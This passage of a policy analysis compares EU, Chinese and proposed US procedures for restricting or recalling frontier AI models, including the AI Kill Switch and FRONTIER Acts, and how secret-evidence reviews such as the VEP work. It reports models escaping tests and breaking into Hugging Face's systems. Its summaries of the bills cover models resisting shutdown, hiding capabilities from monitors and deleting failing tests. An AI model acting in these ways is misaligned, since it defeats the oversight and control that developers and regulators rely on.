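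According to the European Commission, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the relevant companies have signed a public code of practice that describes one way to do this. The code requires a developer to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Unlike California's rules, it requires this report even if nobody was hurt.

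A developer must do this work before releasing a model, so the Commission learns about powerful models early. The developer does not need the Commission's permission for the release and decides when to launch.

### From a question to a recall

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. In its guidance, the Commission calls informal technical talks with companies the office's "first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the Commission can use three formal powers.

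1. **Request information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, an entry in its online edition of the Act, a request has to state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company must supply and by when.
2. **Evaluate the model.** According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this if the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
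3. **Request measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that ignores a request to provide access or take measures risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

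In the second step, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows officials to demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company turn off logs that would record what they are testing. CAISI, by contrast, gets its access by agreement.

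The Commission can also appoint outside experts. Unlike the White House accord, the regulation includes a test of their independence. Officials must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any developer, and whether it has had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert that fails the test.

Article 93 is less precise about when the Commission may take a model off the market. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if it has carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so withdrawal need only meet the general requirement that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction or withdrawal as the most extreme case, and a court would probably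 expect strong reasons for either. But a developer cannot tell from the article what test result would lead to a recall.

A company can settle the matter before that point by offering commitments during talks about a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lutnick gave Anthropic no such assurance when he lifted the controls in June. The Commission can still reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

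### An emergency order and the right to reply

The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and have evidence that at first sight shows a violation.

Companies could dispute the legal basis for this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the AI Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. A developer could argue that an emergency ban is neither an evaluation nor a proceeding about fines, and that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only adds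 a quicker procedure. No court has ruled on the point.

A company's rights depend on the action the Commission plans to take. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The company can see every document that the findings mention, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal documents, but they must promise not to pass on what they see.

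When officials order a restriction or recall, Article 94 of the AI Act gives the company the protections that sellers of ordinary products have. Officials must state the exact grounds and explain how to appeal. Before acting, they must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. Anthropic got 90 minutes and says it was given no details of the threat.

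A developer has two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a decision. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a ban, so the model would stay off the market unless a judge suspended the ban in the meantime. Because a model may be out of date within months, that interim ruling could matter more than the final judgment.

The regulation also lets the Commission require companies to explain, document by document, why information is confidential, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of each deletion. If a company doesn't do this, officials may treat the information as not confidential. But these rules mostly help the parties to a case. The regulation does not require the Commission to tell the public that it has evaluated a model or asked a company to withdraw it.

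### How the Commission has used its powers

The powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

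The Commission first used its new powers three weeks later. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

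By then the Commission was under pressure over the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A trade group for small technology firms complained in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that Europe's response to the first break-in had been "silence". On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

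Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. In November it asked for more. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

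Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced a fine or the withdrawal of any model.

The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Sources told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts had doubted in October that the law reached that far. The Commission's case would be stronger if the companies had already released the same models in the EU, because a developer's duty to assess a model's risks would then clearly apply. If the exemption covers internal testing, the EU has a detailed procedure for recalling a model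 but little control over a new one while it is being tested, when it is least understood.

In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to move faster and use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The Commission's right of access gives it a legal means of checking that California lacks, but it still needs enough specialists and computing power.

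The slow start benefits developers because the company receives written questions and time to answer at each formal step, and the Commission can fine it only on the basis of findings it has seen. However, a dangerous model could stay available for months while the Commission and the company correspond. The Commission can issue an emergency order in such a case, but it has not yet shown how it would decide that a case is urgent enough.

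### China's filing system

In China, officials review a generative AI service before the public can use it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17). In practice this includes ordinary chatbots. The measures do not apply to research or to services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so they give officials less control over a company that only publishes its model's weights for users abroad.

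A developer first tests its own model, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the application and may test the model themselves before passing the application to the national office, which makes the final decision.

The February 2024 version of a public technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, among them content that endangers state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. To check for excessive caution, a third set contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more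 than 5% of those it is asked.

These numbers are more specific than anything the American government has published about its own review, and they show that an agency can publish a pass mark without revealing the test questions. But they limit officials less than they seem to, because the first group of risks includes content that violates "core socialist values" or damages the country's image, and officials decide what those phrases mean. Two reviewers could apply the same 90% rule to the same answers and reach opposite results.

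The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services it has accepted, with the company, location and filing date. The lists included 302 services by the end of 2024. It does not publish a list of rejected applications or the reasons for rejection, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike. Developers may not know the reasons either. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked its competitors for advice and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months.

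Formally, a filing is a record that the company gives the government, not a licence. But the Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to accept a filing, and a company that opens its service without one risks an order to shut it down. This is close to what American critics mean by de facto licensing, except that Chinese law explicitly requires the filing.

Chinese law allows companies to appeal to a higher authority or sue an agency. This protection is weak because the courts answer to the Communist Party and the regulator also polices political speech. A developer that sued would still need the same regulator to accept its next service. OpenAI similarly needs the American government's goodwill, but it could at least expect an independent judge if it sued.

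China's system therefore shows why publishing the rules is not enough. A government can name the office in charge, publish a numerical standard and list every approved service, and still leave a company unable to find out why it failed or to get the decision overturned. The system also focuses mainly on what a model says. A chatbot could give acceptable answers to nearly every question about politics and privacy and still be very good at breaking into computers, the danger that worried American officials in 2026.

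### How the three systems might have handled Fable 5

None of these systems has faced a case quite like Anthropic's in June 2026, but their texts suggest what would have happened.

California's law required Anthropic to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it launched Fable 5. Amazon's discovery would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been harmed and the model had not deceived its developer. State officials could have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but could not have ordered it to do so.

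The European Commission could have ordered an emergency withdrawal if its powers had been in force, but only with initial evidence that Anthropic had violated the AI Act. A bypass alone would be weak evidence, since the Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, not to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. Anthropic could also have cited the outside testing before launch. The Commission would have had a stronger case if the company had known of the flaw and refused to deal with it, which is roughly what American officials say happened.

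A company could also have obeyed an EU order more easily without cutting off every customer, because the order would apply to the European market and a customer's location is much easier to estimate than their nationality. Anyone in the United States could have kept using the model.

In China, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 to the public until officials accepted its filing, so officials could have delayed the release without issuing an order. Their published test might well have missed Amazon's technique, which had nothing to do with forbidden opinions. If officials had held the model back anyway, Anthropic might never have learned why.

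## Bills that would create a public process

Three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick about the Commerce directive have since sponsored bills that would write government power over AI models into law. A bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model that has escaped human control. Another, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe. Congress has not passed either bill.

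### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The text is dated 13 July. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, so the sponsors had a draft before the public knew of it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) linked the bill's introduction to OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its models had carried out the intrusion.

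The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. It would cover a company that runs such a system or builds one into its own product, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

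A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop its model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. It would also have 15 days to report any of the following incidents, if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
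- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- people lose control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of lost control are serious, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission. But the definition is not limited to these examples and does not require harm. Read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished.

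Once the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to act, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. The maximum fine is $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

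The bill gives the company few protections. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but the bill doesn't require anyone to give the company advance notice, written reasons or the evidence. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The bill has no rule on when an order ends.

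Lieu's bill would not have authorised the Commerce directive. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do what they asked, so nobody had lost control of it. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because it began during a test. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, complains that the bill exempts testing and so leaves out the kind of incident that alarmed lawmakers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's models had left. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied.

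### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day. The bill would create a civilian regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Developers that earn and spend more would have more duties, and each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

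| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the department |
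| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed verifier assess its safety measures at least every six months |

Much of this resembles California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. But California lets each company decide how strict to make its safety framework, while the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements through public rulemaking. The auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough.

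A model passes only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because two competent verifiers could examine the same model and disagree about the value of the medicines it might help discover or the chance that it will help someone build a weapon.

Private verifiers, rather than the government, would test the models. They would have access to a company's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would also assess models that the company uses only internally. A verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the regulator saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version with a justification for the deletions, and the Under Secretary could review whether any deletion was too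 broad.

The bill also addresses a weakness of the White House accord, which did not define "independent". An auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if it stopped being independent.

Incident reporting would be broader than in California. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident must be reported even if they cause no harm. Loss of control is one of the three, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

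The bill establishes its regulator, an Under Secretary, in only one sentence, among the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computation, extending the rules to those models would require a new law.

Each violation of the reporting or verification duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The federal Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who had joined the scheme.

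### How an emergency order would work

A bad report from a verifier would not stop a release. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who alone could suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary could also act without a referral. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot repeat it on the same facts.
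2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that the evidence is adequate.
3. **Final order.** This requires a written statement of facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.
4. **Lifting the order.** Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Once the criteria are met, the Secretary has to lift the order. If the developer applies for this, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

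A developer that violated an order would risk a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Anthropic got almost none of these protections in June. The bill would also let a federal judge in Washington overturn a final order as arbitrary, which export law does not allow for an "is informed" letter. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to consider whether the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks, so a similar shutdown could begin and end under a provisional order without a judge ruling on it. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of a provisional order within three days but would not have to publish it.

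Fable 5 probably would not have met the bill's standard. The Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same flaws. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but it doesn't count information as public if people can get it only from other AI models. Anthropic would have had to rely on a different clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and argue that anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5.

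The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from going outside this procedure to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an attempt. This would cover any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, so it might even include a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6.

But officials could avoid the restriction by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models. A future Secretary could describe that risk as an ordinary export-control concern rather than an imminent catastrophe, and send another "is informed" letter.

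### Incident reports and state laws

Moran had introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour, stolen weights or new capabilities, such as speeding up AI research or helping someone make a biological weapon. They would also have to report near misses that caused no harm only because of luck. If a report described an imminent or ongoing danger, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

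The bill gives officials no new power to restrict models. To encourage honest reports, it bars governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it, except to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Under that exception, Commerce officials could respond to a report about a model's hacking skills with an export-control letter, the outcome a developer would fear most after June.

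Obernolte and Trahan first released a much larger proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million to develop voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act is an updated version of the parts that concern the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases' *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

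The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the blocked laws would include a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

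The FRONTIER Act would block fewer kinds of state law, but with no end date. States could not impose their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets. The public would lose these laws but gain outside verification, which California does not require. If a later administration failed to enforce the federal rules, state attorneys general could still sue under them, but state legislatures could not write replacements.

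### What the bills offer on the House's five concerns

The House members mainly asked Lutnick about authority, evidence, notice, equal treatment and conditions for lifting the directive. The table compares the three introduced bills on these points.

| Concern | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA, after an incident | Commerce Secretary, when a catastrophe is imminent | Commerce Secretary, only to require reports |
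| Evidence | Report to Congress; no duty to show the company anything | Written findings for a final order; full access at a hearing | The developer's own report |
| Notice before an order | None required | Required unless there is no time | No power to restrict a model |
| Equal treatment | Same revenue and computing thresholds for all | Same thresholds for all; any published test methods apply | Commerce sets thresholds by regulation |
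| Conditions for lifting | None | Stated in every order | No power to restrict a model |

None of the bills fully addresses equal treatment. Published thresholds make coverage consistent, but officials could still act against one developer and leave a rival with a similar model alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the relevant risks before making a final finding. This would make cases easier to compare, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods.

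### Where the bills stand

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also received Moran's reporting bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The White House may also be an obstacle, because Axios described it in June as sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies.

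Senators have gone further than the House in some respects. On 21 July Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. In September a bipartisan group was negotiating another safety bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. A Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

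On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Two weeks later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a measure that relies on disclosure, with the Federal Trade Commission as the enforcer. Meanwhile, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

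### Whether a kill switch is itself a danger

CyberScoop's opinion piece argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a backdoor that attackers will try to use. An attacker who took over an AI company's shutdown controls could disable the model for every bank, power company and hospital that relied on it. The piece compares Lieu's bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994.

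The comparison to the Clipper Chip is imperfect because the chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas Lieu's bill leaves the controls with the company. Developers of hosted models already have such controls, as Anthropic showed when it took both models offline within hours. The bill would therefore add little for an attacker to exploit, unless CISA's standards led every company to build the same mechanism with the same flaw.

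A shutdown could also do harm without any attacker. If a model were helping to run a power grid, turning it off might cause the failure officials wanted to prevent. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) expresses this fear in its headline. Lieu's bill would require CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and lesser measures, such as slowing a model down or switching customers to an earlier version. These are sensible precautions, but the bill wouldn't require customers to have a backup ready.

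DW raises the opposite concern, that an advanced model might learn to get around the switch. That is a reason to test the switch regularly, which the bill does not explicitly require. Supporters say reliable controls would let companies move faster. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if its makers must keep a kill switch ready. But foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 when no such law existed. A statute with narrow grounds and a time limit could give them more confidence than they have under the present uncertainty. The FRONTIER Act is closer to such a statute than Lieu's bill is.

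### Licensing, China and open models

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, reportedly warned that voluntary government review would become mandatory licensing. Events have partly supported him. The executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but by September senators were discussing a power to block models. However, the break-ins that summer explain the change at least as well. The GPT-5.6 launch also showed that companies may wait for officials' approval even without a licensing law.

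Neither House bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers, not the models. It bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current registration, but registering takes only a fee and a form about the company's owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration. Sacks could reply that a register and a network of licensed verifiers would make it easy for a later Congress to add an approval requirement. That is true, though Congress would have to add it in a public vote.

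Licensing can also protect established companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. Franklin responds in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The most expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so they fall on the incumbents. A smaller rival would still need a yearly audit once its revenue passed $50 million, but it would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI by then, so the audit is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

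The objection about China is that any delay lets its developers catch up. President Trump gave this reason when he postponed the executive order in May. The objection applies more to Warner's bill, which involves testing before deployment, than to the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company publish its report on the day of release. An emergency order would cause a real delay, but only for a model that officials believed could soon cause a catastrophe. Some people in the industry think slowing down can be worthwhile. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that Lieu's office reposted, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the government in August to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

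Open-weight models are a bigger problem for both bills. A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside Lieu's bill, though CISA could change the definitions. The FRONTIER Act treats open and closed models alike. A developer that put the weights of a hosted model online would have to publish a new risk report first or at the same time. The Secretary could also forbid the release of weights in an emergency, but an order could not remove copies already downloaded, and it would have little effect on a company like Z.ai that publishes its weights from China.

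### Abuse by a future administration

A power that Congress creates in good faith could pass to officials who want to punish a critic or help a favoured company. Lieu's bill is especially open to such abuse because it defines lost control so broadly. A Secretary who disliked a developer could probably find some unintended behaviour in its model, order a shutdown without giving the company reasons and then ignore its request for reconsideration. The Secretary could also order the company to cut off particular users.

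The FRONTIER Act has better protections, but the Commerce Secretary would control most of the process. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, could overrule that official's advice, and would make the final decision after a hearing on whether the Secretary's own order was justified. During the first 45 days, Congress could see the order but could lift it only by passing a law. Letting a judge review provisional orders would remove much of the danger but slow the process somewhat.

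Rejecting both bills would still leave developers exposed to abuse. The Commerce Department has already taken two models offline under a disputed reading of export law, and Lutnick reserved the right to do it again. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would give officials clearer power than they have now, but it would also give developers deadlines, evidence and eventually judicial review. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how tightly Congress restricts the use of export controls against models, because officials who could still use them would have little reason to accept the new limits.

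## How other government decisions on secret evidence are reviewed

The White House's cyber office says it cannot release any part of its seven-page review framework. Yet the government has published the rules for three other processes that depend on classified facts. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials decide whether to tell software makers about flaws that government hackers could exploit. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists.

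| | VEP | CFIUS | Surveillance court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Charter, criteria and a few figures | Statute, deadlines, presidential orders and yearly totals | Statute, redacted versions of important opinions and yearly statistics |
| Secret | The flaws, the votes and the number withheld | Companies' filings and intelligence reports | Applications, targets and hearings |
| Who checks | Congress's intelligence committees | Congress and the D.C. Circuit | The judges, sometimes an outside adviser, and the Inspector General |
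| Known failure | Agencies did not follow it for three years | The president ordered a sale without showing the company any evidence | The FBI gave judges wrong and incomplete facts |

### Software flaws the government keeps

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If the NSA keeps a zero-day secret, it can use it to break into foreign computers. But criminals and other governments may find the same flaw and use it against Americans. Agencies use the VEP to decide which concern matters more in each case.

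The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, which it said was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" them. ODNI did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. During those years only the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, and it did so internally.

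The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2014 and sued that July. According to EFF, the government first said the process was too secret to release even a word. It then produced a version that left out every reference to "offensive" use of flaws, arguing that even admitting such use would damage national security. EFF showed the court how much officials had already said in public, and in January 2016 the government restored most of the text.

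By then this was the only document still in dispute, according to the court's order in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. National Security Agency et al*. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg read it in private and let the NSA keep the remaining passages secret, including the names of small offices that took part.

In Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the AI review framework, the government again claims that releasing a policy document would damage national security. EFF's earlier case doesn't prove this claim wrong, but it gives a judge reason to read the document before accepting it. Protect Democracy may have a harder case than EFF did, because officials had described the VEP on the record but have mostly described the AI framework in private briefings and anonymous remarks. EFF waited 20 months for a readable copy, and several generations of AI models could come out in that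 time.

The first Trump administration published a full charter on 15 November 2017. According to The Washington Times (2017), concern was growing at the time about the government's stock of hacking tools, some of which had escaped its control and been used by others in large attacks. A law review article, *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), discusses two of the best-known cases, the WannaCry and NotPetya malware.

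The charter lists four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether the maker can repair it.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is and whether agencies have another way to get the same result.
- **Commercial relations:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
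- **Foreign relations:** how other countries would react.

An attacker can't learn from this list which flaws the NSA holds. The charter also names the participating agencies, including the Commerce, Treasury and State departments as well as the NSA and the CIA. This matters because the NSA benefits from keeping flaws secret. Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA director responsible for the threshold for covered frontier models and requires consultation with only three other officials.

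But the charter sets no weights for its considerations, so two review boards could answer every question identically and still disagree about whether to disclose a flaw. Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging the risk. Even Microsoft, where she once worked, finds it hard to trace where its own vulnerable code has ended up.

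Outsiders also lack the figures needed to judge the results. A 2019 law, now section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires a classified annual report to Congress on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. A short unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that software makers are known to have fixed. In 2022, Congress required the appendix to be published.

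ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three paragraphs long. It says the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 10 it had considered in earlier years and kept secret. It does not say how many flaws were repaired, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. According to Zero Day, this was the only appendix available by early 2025, although ODNI should have produced one for every year since 2018.

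Officials have long said they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, they withheld only about four that year, but the appendix does not include the number withheld. The process exempts from review flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zero Day that the public does not know how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them.

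Only the reporting duties are set by law, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, worries that a future policy could keep flaws secret unless there is a reason to disclose them. Because the charter is published, outsiders could at least notice if an administration openly reversed it.

### Foreign purchases of American companies

CFIUS gives companies more protection because Congress wrote most of its procedure into law. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, whose voting members include the heads of the Commerce, Defense, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Section 4565 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title sets a time limit for each stage:

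1. **Review.** The committee has 45 days from the day it accepts a company's notice of the deal.
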